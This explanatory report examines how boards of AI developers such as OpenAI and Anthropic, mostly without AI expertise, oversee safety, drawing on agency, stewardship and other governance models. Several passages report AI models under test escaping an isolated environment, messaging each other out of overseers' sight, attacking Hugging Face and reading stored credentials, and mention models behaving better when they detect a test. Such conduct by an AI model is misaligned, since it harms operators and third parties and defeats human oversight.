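# How non-expert boards oversee AI developers and shape their safety culture

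## What a board does, who sits on those of AI developers, and what "non-expert" means

A board of directors has final authority over a company or charity. Directors usually have other jobs and meet several times a year, while the executives, led by a chief executive, run the organisation day to day. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves decisions too big for managers to take alone, such as a merger or a share listing. Directors also have to monitor risk by finding out what could seriously harm the company or other people and checking that managers are dealing with it.

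AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general AI models, have boards too, but these boards oversee different kinds of risk. Before a release decision, which is the choice of whether to make a model available inside the company or to customers, someone has to judge whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, break into other people's computers or act against its operators' instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Staff apply the framework, and directors mostly hear the result.

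Most of those directors have no professional training in AI, which makes theirs a non-expert board, even if its members are distinguished in other fields. Directors can hire a chief executive or read a balance sheet without technical training, but they may not be able to question a technical judgment in a way that could change the decision.

### Directors, executives and owners

Chief executives often sit on the boards that supervise them, which blurs the line between directors and executives. Sam Altman sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's directors include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Companies therefore add independent directors, who are not employees and have no ties judged likely to bias their decisions. Who counts as independent depends largely on who makes that judgement, and often it is the board itself. Two bankers who joined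 OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, wants the company to publish its standard for deciding who counts as independent.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive can lose their own seats. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023 and then brought him back. Adam D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

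In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who work for the shareholders' benefit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. The legal form allows Anthropic to do this but doesn't require it. The board decides how to weigh the interests against each other, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out.

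OpenAI also has a controlling non-profit, which is a charity. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the charity has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls is a PBC, OpenAI Group. The Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares at that time, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, special voting rights let the Foundation alone appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

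Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so the charity's directors are mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) criticizes it as a structural conflict of interest, because the same people owe duties to both a charitable mission and a business with investors.

Founder voting control is a third arrangement, in which a company's founders keep a majority of the votes whatever share of the company they own. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 with a version of it. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds another single share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal's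 *Anthropic opens at $111.50* (2026) notes that people who buy Anthropic's stock on the exchange cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself and would have to work through the directors it elects.

### The information gap

The information gap is the difference between what managers and technical staff know and what the board knows. Suppose managers correctly tell a board that a new model has passed its safety tests. The directors know only that it passed, but the staff who ran the tests also know how long they spent trying to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, how close it came to the threshold, whether it showed signs of recognising a test, and which colleague thought the result meant little.

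Boards lack some knowledge because it never reaches them, and some because it arrives in a form their members cannot interpret. Training in AI would help directors interpret test results, but it would help much less with results they never receive.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its worst known safety failure, in which models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed as early as May that AI agents working on separate tasks were writing to each other on an improvised message board, but had not understood the significance. The company has acknowledged that the monitors meant to read the models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and can halt a release.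 Nobody outside knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier containment failures. If they did not, and the committee had heard only that testing was going ahead in isolation, its members would have had little reason to doubt it, whether or not they were AI researchers.

### Safety culture

Directors cannot watch every test, so they depend on the organisation's safety culture to guide staff when nobody senior is looking. The term usually refers to the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals.

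The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and defined it in 1991 in *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at nuclear plants overriding priority and the attention their significance warrants. The definition deliberately includes organisations. INSAG-4 makes management responsible for the framework (policies, resources, clear duties) and asks staff at every level to respond to it with a questioning attitude, so on this account a safety culture can fail among senior managers as well as among plant operators.

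Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the broader theory of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). He divided culture into three layers. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as procedures and published documents. Espoused values are what members say they care about. Basic assumptions, the deepest layer, are beliefs that a group has learned from solving past problems and that its members no longer notice or argue about. Schein held that when the layers conflict, the assumptions are the better guide to behaviour.

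Schein's layers fit AI developers fairly well. A safety framework is an artefact. The statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the company has a culture where "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing" is an espoused value. Reuters quoted it in a report that The Straits Times published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A director could read both documents closely and still not know what an engineer at the company expects to happen to someone who asks to delay a launch by two weeks.

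Critics have already accused OpenAI of having a poor safety culture. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on keeping more advanced AI systems under human control, left in May 2024 and said the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. Leike had inside knowledge but later joined Anthropic, a competitor, and Bonta is suing the company. Neither charge is a measurement of the culture, though Leike made his two years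 before the attack.

### The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Foundation board has grown by three since the summer of 2026. The foundation announced Vélez and Vince in July, and in September it announced Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend. Anthropic last announced an appointment in April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan and named the seven directors listed below. It is now unclear whether one of them, Jay Kreps, still has a seat. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) counted him among the trust's appointees in April, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article from the weeks before the listing, names six directors and leaves him out.

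| Board | Director | Professional background | On the safety committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; led cancer-drug development at Genentech; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | No |
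| OpenAI Foundation | Zico Kolter | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; specialist in AI safety and robustness | Yes (chair) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Financier; founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Named in 2024; current seat unconfirmed |
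| OpenAI Foundation | David Vélez | Engineer and banker; founder and chief executive of Nubank | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY; former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | Yes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive; AI researcher, formerly at Google and OpenAI | No |
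| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | President; former risk manager at Stripe and head of safety and policy at OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic | Yasmin Razavi | General partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic | Jay Kreps (seat in doubt) | Chief executive of the software company Confluent | No |
| Anthropic | Reed Hastings (lead independent director) | Co-founder and former chief executive of Netflix | No |
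| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Yes |
| Anthropic | Vas Narasimhan | Physician; chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have non-expert boards. Two of OpenAI's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, are AI researchers. At Anthropic, one of the seven directors is, or two counting Daniela Amodei. Her work at OpenAI centred on risk mitigation and operational oversight, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

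Where the experts sit matters more than how many there are. OpenAI has put both AI researchers on its board, Kolter and Christiano, on the safety committee, a change from May 2024, when the directors leading it were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). But they attend the board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, only as non-voting observers. None of the nine directors who vote on both boards is an AI researcher. The only AI researcher on Anthropic's board is its chief executive, whose judgment the other directors are there to check. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

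Few people have this expertise without ties to the industry, because much of what is known about how the largest models fail comes from work inside the companies that build them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and there he recuses himself from all model evaluations and from everything involving OpenAI.

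Founders also dominate the other large American developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, both through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 in an offering that concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive. AI models are only part of what these three companies do, so their directors must oversee model safety alongside other businesses, such as advertising or rockets.

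### Degrees of non-expertise

"Non-expert" covers people who know very different amounts about the decisions they face. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and knows what it is like to hold back a product that might do harm. But drug trials have endpoints fixed in advance and an outside regulator who can refuse approval, whereas AI developers design many of their own tests and set their own thresholds. Unlike a drug, an AI model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it will in use.

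Nakasone's background is more relevant to the events of July 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and a former head of Cyber Command understands how serious that is. But his career taught him about human intruders, who have employers and motives. Explaining why a model under training would start looking for a way out of its test environment requires an understanding of the training.

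D'Angelo and Kreps know software engineering, and could probably tell when a schedule is unrealistic or a system is badly isolated. But in conventional software an engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, whereas an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values set during training, and a correction that works on every test case may leave the fault in place elsewhere. Banks estimate much of their risk from long records of past losses, a habit that Vince, a former chief risk officer, has to unlearn because the failures that most worry AI researchers have few or no precedents.

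The people who chose many of these directors were not looking for AI researchers. When Hastings joined Anthropic's board, the trust's chair cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's "societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Those qualities are sensible reasons to choose someone to oversee a chief executive, but they are less help when a director has to decide whether a set of test results is missing something.

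Training in AI also does not qualify a director to judge every technical question. If the committee had to decide whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist who is not on the committee, might be a better judge of the biology than Kolter, whose field is machine learning.

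## What models of public and non-profit governance tell a non-expert board to do

Charities, schools and governments have long put people without technical training in charge of people who have it. Scholars and consultants who study these institutions have produced several models of what a non-expert board should do. Few of them had AI developers in mind, so it helps to apply their advice to one hypothetical case.

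Suppose a chief executive asks the board to approve the release of a new AI model on Thursday, as planned. Staff have finished every safety test except one, which measures how much the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen and needs another ten days. The chief executive says the partial results look fine and that earlier models passed easily. No director can tell whether partial results like these are informative.

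### Control the chief executive, or support them?

Agency theory, which comes from economics, is about a principal who delegates work to an agent but cannot simply trust the agent to do it as the principal wants. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the research, explains that trouble arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot easily verify what the agent is doing. In a company, the shareholders are the principal and the managers are the agent, and the board's main job is to watch the managers on the shareholders' behalf.

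Principals have two remedies. They can gather information about the agent's behaviour through budgets, reports and boards of directors, or they can pay for results, for example with share options, so that the agent gains when the principals do. Paying for results works less well when the results depend heavily on luck or are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for AI safety. A dangerous release brings in revenue at once, but it might not cause harm until a year later or, by luck, might never do so.

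A board that followed agency theory would therefore keep in mind that the chief executive has an interest in reassuring it. It would ask for the partial results and the testers' opinion of them, and it might hire an outside reviewer. But more information helps a board only if its directors can interpret it. Eisenhardt's example of shirking is a research scientist who spends company time on a private project so complex that management cannot detect it. Directors could have as much trouble understanding the partial results as those managers have understanding the scientist's work.

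Board members might also monitor the wrong things. Miller (2002), in *The Board as a Monitor of Organizational Activity*, studied twelve non-profit boards and found that members tended to monitor whatever matched their own professional or personal competence, and paid less attention to progress on the mission. The sample is small, but if the pattern carries over, a board with several bankers would check the launch's finances carefully and accept the pathogen test results without checking them.

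Stewardship theorists assume instead that managers want to do a good job and will look after the organisation's resources, so the board should work as their partner and improve their decisions. *Understanding the governance of non-profit organizations* (Cornforth, 2001) discusses this theory alongside agency theory and several others. A board acting as a partner would ask the chief executive what would help, such as whether more staff or computing power could finish the test by Thursday, or whether the company could launch other products first. A chief executive who expects help also has less reason to hide a delay.

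A good steward can be honestly mistaken. A chief executive who sincerely believes the model is safe will offer the same reassurance as one who is covering something up, and non-expert directors cannot improve the technical part of the decision in either case. Stewardship theorists address this problem by recommending that directors be chosen for their expertise, but a board without the relevant expertise can offer little on the technical question except its agreement.

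Researchers have tested both theories, with mixed results. Eisenhardt judged agency theory empirically valid, particularly in combination with other perspectives. Two years later, Donaldson and Davis's *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* tested the claim that shareholders do better when different people serve as chair and chief executive, a safeguard agency theorists recommend. The results did not support the claim and gave some support to stewardship theory. *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories*, by Bernstein, Buse and Bilimoria, compared the views of chairs and chief executives at 474 non-profits. The two groups differed significantly on matters such as the board's performance and its meetings, and the researchers took this as support for agency theory. The support is fairly weak, since two people can disagree about how a meeting went without having conflicting interests. None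 of this research measured whether boards of either kind catch dangerous mistakes.

Cornforth, of the Open University Business School, thinks picking one theory is a mistake. Boards have to both control managers and work with them, and he calls this a paradox that directors must manage because they cannot remove it. Working with managers can unintentionally weaken a board's control over them. Cornforth quotes the convenor of the Scottish Parent Teacher Council, who complained in 1995 that parents on school boards often began to "identify more with management" and united to defend the head teacher. Directors who have spent a year helping a chief executive prepare a launch may find it just as hard to oppose that launch.

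### Setting limits in advance

John and Miriam Carver (2001), in *Le modèle Policy Governance et les organismes sans but lucratif*, tell boards to stop approving staff plans altogether. Policy Governance, the model John Carver created, divides every decision in an organisation into ends and means. Ends are decisions about what results the organisation should produce, for whom, and at what cost or priority. All other decisions are means, however important.

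The board sets the ends and leaves the means to the chief executive, but it lists in writing the means it would find unacceptable even if they worked, because they are imprudent or unethical. The chief executive may then do anything the list does not prohibit. The Carvers say this saves directors from being "amateurs supervising professionals". They want board members who can think conceptually and look far ahead, and they advise against recruiting people whose skills mirror those of the staff, so on their account an AI developer's board does not need an AI researcher.

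A board writes each limit broadly at first, then adds detail until it would accept any reasonable interpretation. For example, it might narrow a ban on endangering the finances to a ban on any single purchase above $100,000. The board then checks compliance with the limits as written, using a report from the chief executive, the judgement of a disinterested outsider such as an auditor, or its own inspection.

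In the hypothetical case, whether the board can answer the request without technical knowledge depends on what the directors wrote before it arrived. If they had ruled that the chief executive must not release a model until staff complete every test in the safety framework, the chief executive would be asking for an exemption, and the board could refuse without knowing any biology. If they had only prohibited release "without adequate testing", the chief executive could argue that completing all the tests but one is adequate. The directors would then have to decide whether that interpretation is reasonable, which again requires answering the technical question they could not answer.

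Even the strict rule depends on somebody knowing which tests belong in the framework, and a list written for last year's model may omit a test needed for this year's. At AI developers, staff have most of that knowledge. But the Carvers insist that a board must work out its limits from its own values, and that approving a staff draft is no substitute.

Policy Governance also fits badly with committees that have power over releases. The International Policy Governance Association's *Policy Governance Source Document* bars a board from giving a committee any job that interferes with or duplicates the chief executive's. The SSC at OpenAI, which can halt a release, would probably break this rule. The rule exists because the board can't hold the chief executive accountable for a decision that a committee made. That concern is sensible at a family service agency, but it is weaker where one bad release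 could do harm that firing the chief executive would not repair.

The wording of the board's ends also matters a great deal in this model. In February 2026 a scholar of non-profit accountability, writing in The Conversation, reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, and argued that this would make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. The change may be less significant than it seems, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already stated the mission without that word. A board that used Policy Governance could also protect safety through its list of unacceptable means, even if its mission statement didn't mention safety.

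Policy Governance is mostly prescription, but Nobbie (2001) evaluated it in *Testing the Implementation, Board Performance and Organizational Effectiveness*. Non-profits that followed the model more fully scored better on achieving their goals, on internal processes and on the chief executive's job satisfaction. Non-profits using the model also scored better than a random sample of non-profits on goals and job satisfaction. But they did no better than organisations whose boards had trained with the National Center for Nonprofit Boards, which suggests that the benefit came from board training in general. Boards that seek out training may also be better run to begin with.

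### Asking what the problem is

*Governance as Leadership* (Chait, Ryan and Taylor, 2004) criticises most writing about boards as lists of dos and don'ts, and describes three modes of thinking that a board should be able to move between. In the fiduciary mode, directors look after assets and check that the organisation obeys the law and keeps to its mission. In the strategic mode, they work with managers to set priorities and allocate resources. In the generative mode, directors and executives try to make sense of an unclear situation and decide what the problem is.

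Their example is a loan of 21 Monets from Boston's Museum of Fine Arts to a casino in Las Vegas. A fiduciary board would ask about insurance, security and any restrictions that came with the bequests. Strategic questions would include whether visitors would stay away from Boston and how the association with Las Vegas would affect the museum's reputation. Generative questions are more basic, such as whether a museum should lend art to the highest bidder and how conservative an institution it wants to be.

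Directors in the fiduciary mode would respond to the unfinished test by checking whether a Thursday release breaks the safety framework or any promise to regulators. In the strategic mode, they would ask what waiting ten days would cost in sales and whether a competitor is about to launch. In the generative mode, they might ask why the launch date stayed fixed when the test slipped, or what staff will expect next time if the board agrees. Directors don't need a technical background to ask these questions, and they could learn a good deal about the company's safety culture from the answers.

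A board can have an excellent discussion of what sort of company it wants to run and still not know whether the model due for release on Thursday is dangerous. Chait and colleagues also argue that leaders exercise their greatest power when they frame an issue, and here the chief executive has already framed it. "One test is outstanding" sounds like a scheduling matter, but the same facts could be described as "We do not yet know whether this model helps people make pathogens." Chait and colleagues want directors to leave the boardroom, learn at the organisation's edges and value open disagreement above consensus. Directors who did so might meet someone who would describe the missing test in terms of the danger.

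The model rests on its authors' experience and on interviews, not on a comparison of boards' results. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Problem Boards or Board Problem* reports that they asked 28 governance consultants about recent work with troubled boards, and that 19 blamed ignorance or confusion about the board's role. The interviews suggest that many directors do not know what their job is, but they do not show that boards make better decisions if they learn the generative mode.

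### The right to be wrong

Democracies give elected civilians command over officers who know far more about war. In *Armed Servants* (2005), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applies agency theory to this relationship, with civilians as the principal and the armed forces as their agents. In his model, military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

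Feaver was arguing against Samuel Huntington, whose 1950s theory left policy to civilians and operations to officers. According to the summary of Feaver's book in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War, and the United States prevailed anyway. A board that accepted this argument would not treat testing as a matter for the engineers alone and could ask about any detail.

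In a 2021 article that the National Defense University gives to senior officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn explain that civilians command the military because voters choose them and can remove them, not because they are wiser. Civilians therefore "have a right to be wrong". By the same principle, a company's directors may delay the launch for reasons every engineer considers foolish, and the engineers have to comply.

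Feaver and Kohn also say that military officers owe civilians a range of options, including unwelcome ones, rather than a single recommendation. American generals like to offer their "best military advice", which can sound like a threat to civilians, because a president who rejects it will face criticism if it leaks. In 2006, distinguished officers disagreed about whether George W. Bush should send more troops to Iraq, so there was no one best advice for him to take.

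On this model, the board should send the chief executive's request back and ask for alternatives. The company could release on Thursday, wait ten days, or release first to a small group of vetted customers. The board should hear the case for each option from someone who favours it. Directors who cannot judge a test can still notice that the people who ran it want to wait.

The right to be wrong, however, covers a board that mistakenly approves the model as well as one that mistakenly delays it, so the principle establishes who decides but does not improve the decision. The justification is also weaker in a company, because the people a pathogen might harm did not elect the directors and cannot remove them. A board cannot be sure that its punishments will last, either. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

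In *Armed Servants*, Feaver tried to explain how civilians and officers behave, and he tested his explanation against the record of the Cold War and the years after. The right to be wrong, by contrast, is a principle of democratic theory that no experiment could confirm. In *Right or Wrong*, which looks back over thirty years, Feaver (2025) concluded that this right strains military professionals, and he urged scholars to work on norms that build trust between the two sides. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses one such norm from the scholar Golby, who thought it less useful to ask whether officers should resign over bad decisions than whether they gave candid advice beforehand. For the staff running the pathogen test, that would mean giving candid advice before Thursday.

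### Protecting the people who know

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has less confidence in the board. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), he argues that a board cannot stand up to a chief executive unless people inside the company can safely tell it the truth. His model is the independent agency, a government body that the president does not directly control. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The bank funds itself with interest on government securities. Caputo writes that without such protections, a president might use the bank to overheat the economy before every election.

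Safety staff at OpenAI had nothing comparable in 2024. A Preparedness Team looked for dangerous abilities in new models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership changed every year, and no rule protected anyone from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on people the chief executive controlled for its information. Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments, that members be protected from removal and report directly to the board, and that their money come from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

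A protected team could tell the directors itself how informative the partial results are. If it wanted the ten days and the chief executive did not, the board would at least know they disagreed. That matters a great deal to non-experts, who can recognise a disagreement even if they cannot resolve it. But the board would have no good way to check the team's judgement. If the team were too relaxed about pathogens, or too cautious about everything, the directors might not find out, and if they did, its protection from removal would make it hard to replace.

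Caputo concedes that the arrangement would slow decisions and cost money, and that AI developers would still need outside regulation. He argues by analogy and cites no company that has tried it.

The analogy has also lost some of its force since Caputo wrote. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of Caputo's two examples, at will (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the court upheld the independence of Caputo's other example, the Federal Reserve. President Trump had declared one of its governors, Lisa Cook, removed over alleged false statements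 on mortgage agreements (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*).

These rulings concern presidents, and companies can still promise their safety staff any protection they like. But the trade commissioners lost their protection even though an act of Congress had granted it. A safety team's protection would depend on contracts and internal rules that the company could rewrite.

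### Representatives, experts and rubber stamps

The models also differ on who should sit on the board. Cornforth finds the sharpest contrast between stewardship theory, in which board members should be experts, and what he calls the democratic perspective, in which they should be lay people who represent the organisation's members or the public. Anyone may stand for election to a democratic board, and expertise is not a central requirement.

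British governments have tried both appointed and representative boards. From the early 1980s, Conservative governments moved many public bodies to appointed boards, and critics objected that a self-selected elite was taking over. When those governments took further education colleges out of local authority control, they required at least half the governors to come from business. In 1999, a Labour government added representatives of staff, students, the local authority and the community to the college boards.

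At an AI developer, a board of experts would estimate what the pathogen test is likely to show, while a board of representatives would ask whether the people exposed to the risk would accept it in order to launch ten days earlier. A board needs answers to both questions. Feaver's civilians and the Carvers' directors are both representatives, and the Carvers' directors speak for an organisation's legal or moral owners. Caputo's proposal would partly meet both needs by placing protected experts below the board, so that directors could remain lay people.

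It is less clear whom the directors would represent. Cornforth points out that a charity's principal might be its founders, funders, members or the people it serves. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work for humanity, but humanity cannot give a board instructions, so the directors must decide what it would want. Some directors also answer to investors.

Other research describes what boards actually do, and its findings are discouraging. Managerial hegemony theory holds that professional managers have taken control of large organisations and that boards mostly legitimise their decisions. Cornforth cites a 1971 study of American directors by Myles Mace, who found that boards stayed out of strategy except in a crisis. In 1989 Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver found some improvement, but the chief executive still usually held power in normal times. A 1992 study of Canadian non-profits identified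 five patterns of power, and in one of the most common, the chief executive dominated the board. These studies are old and none concerns AI. Still, a request to release a model on schedule while one test is running late looks routine, and on this evidence most boards would probably agree to it.

### What a board may not accept

In May 2026 David Schizer, a legal scholar and former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Musk's lawyers called him as an expert on non-profit governance at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that his fees had reached between $300,000 and $375,000, Piedmont Exedra reported. He gave the court an answer that required no technical judgement. His answers took Musk's version of events as given.

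In that version, Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model later proves safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. A board also cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. It may properly dismiss a chief executive who it finds is not advancing the mission.

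The chief executive in the hypothetical case has done none of this. They told the board about the unfinished test and asked for permission. They would cross Schizer's line by releasing the model without asking, or by calling the test optional when the safety framework requires it. Directors could check for either by reading the framework and talking to the testers. Schizer's standard offers little guidance on how to respond to an honest request.

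Musk lost the case when the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Schizer's account of what boards customarily do therefore remains the opinion of an expert paid by one side.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked that opinion, arguing that Schizer knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a non-profit board's responsibilities. Directors can likewise ask whether a safety review took place and whether the chief executive told the truth about it without knowing about AI, but they need that knowledge to decide whether ten more days of testing are worth the wait.

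## Who appoints the directors of AI developers

Whoever appoints a board's directors decides how much those directors know about AI and how safely they can disagree with the chief executive. At Meta, one founder has enough votes to choose the directors alone. OpenAI's directors choose one another. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses some directors and the founders choose others, and the trust and the founders probably have to agree on who fills one seat.

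### One founder with most of the votes

Anyone with more than half of a company's votes can choose its entire board, and Mark Zuckerberg has that majority at Meta. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them and return.

Other shareholders can put proposals to Meta's annual meeting, but they cannot pass one that Zuckerberg opposes. Meta spent years resisting activists who used those meetings to raise concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. SpaceX's listing also concentrated power in Elon Musk.

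Training in AI is of limited use to directors in this position, because the person they might need to overrule can remove them. Founder control does protect a founder who wants to be careful. If Zuckerberg decided to hold back a dangerous model, no investor could force Meta to release it. But the decision would depend on his judgement, and the board could do little more than advise.

### Directors who choose one another

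The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. They also appoint every director of OpenAI Group. Microsoft cannot appoint any, despite its large shareholding. The Group's shareholders have a limited power to remove directors, but only the Foundation can name replacements, so it might replace a removed director with someone similar.

The overlap between the two boards weakens this arrangement. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so if the Foundation wanted to replace that board for being careless about a release, those nine would have to vote on their own seats. One of them is Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the Group's board is supposed to oversee. The Foundation's other two directors, the AI researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could not outvote them.

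The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but they do not appoint any directors. Those conditions could change. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If OpenAI's structure hindered a listing at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

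OpenAI's directors have reversed a decision under pressure from people who had no power to appoint them. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares in the company, then pressed for his return. The board gave way after five days, and two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion at the time. It is now reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so staff and investors would have far more to lose from a similar decision.

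### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Israel told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

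Anthropic had planned for a body of this kind since 2021, when its first large investment agreement provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Its lawyers then spent two years looking for weaknesses in the design before the body was due to elect its first director. Anthropic explained its reasoning in 2023. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over the harm it might do them, but AI could also harm a great many members of the public who have no contract with its developer and so cannot negotiate. The law on PBCs lets directors take those people into account, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first.

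Anthropic created a shareholder with no interest in profit, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Its five trustees elect and remove directors with a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trust cannot sell. Delaware law allows a trust to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and the LTBT's purpose is the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly change the company.

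Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a yearlong search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. The trust is therefore self-perpetuating, like the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but no trustee runs the company. The short terms may be a weakness because a trustee, unlike a governor of the Federal Reserve, has to think about renewal every year.

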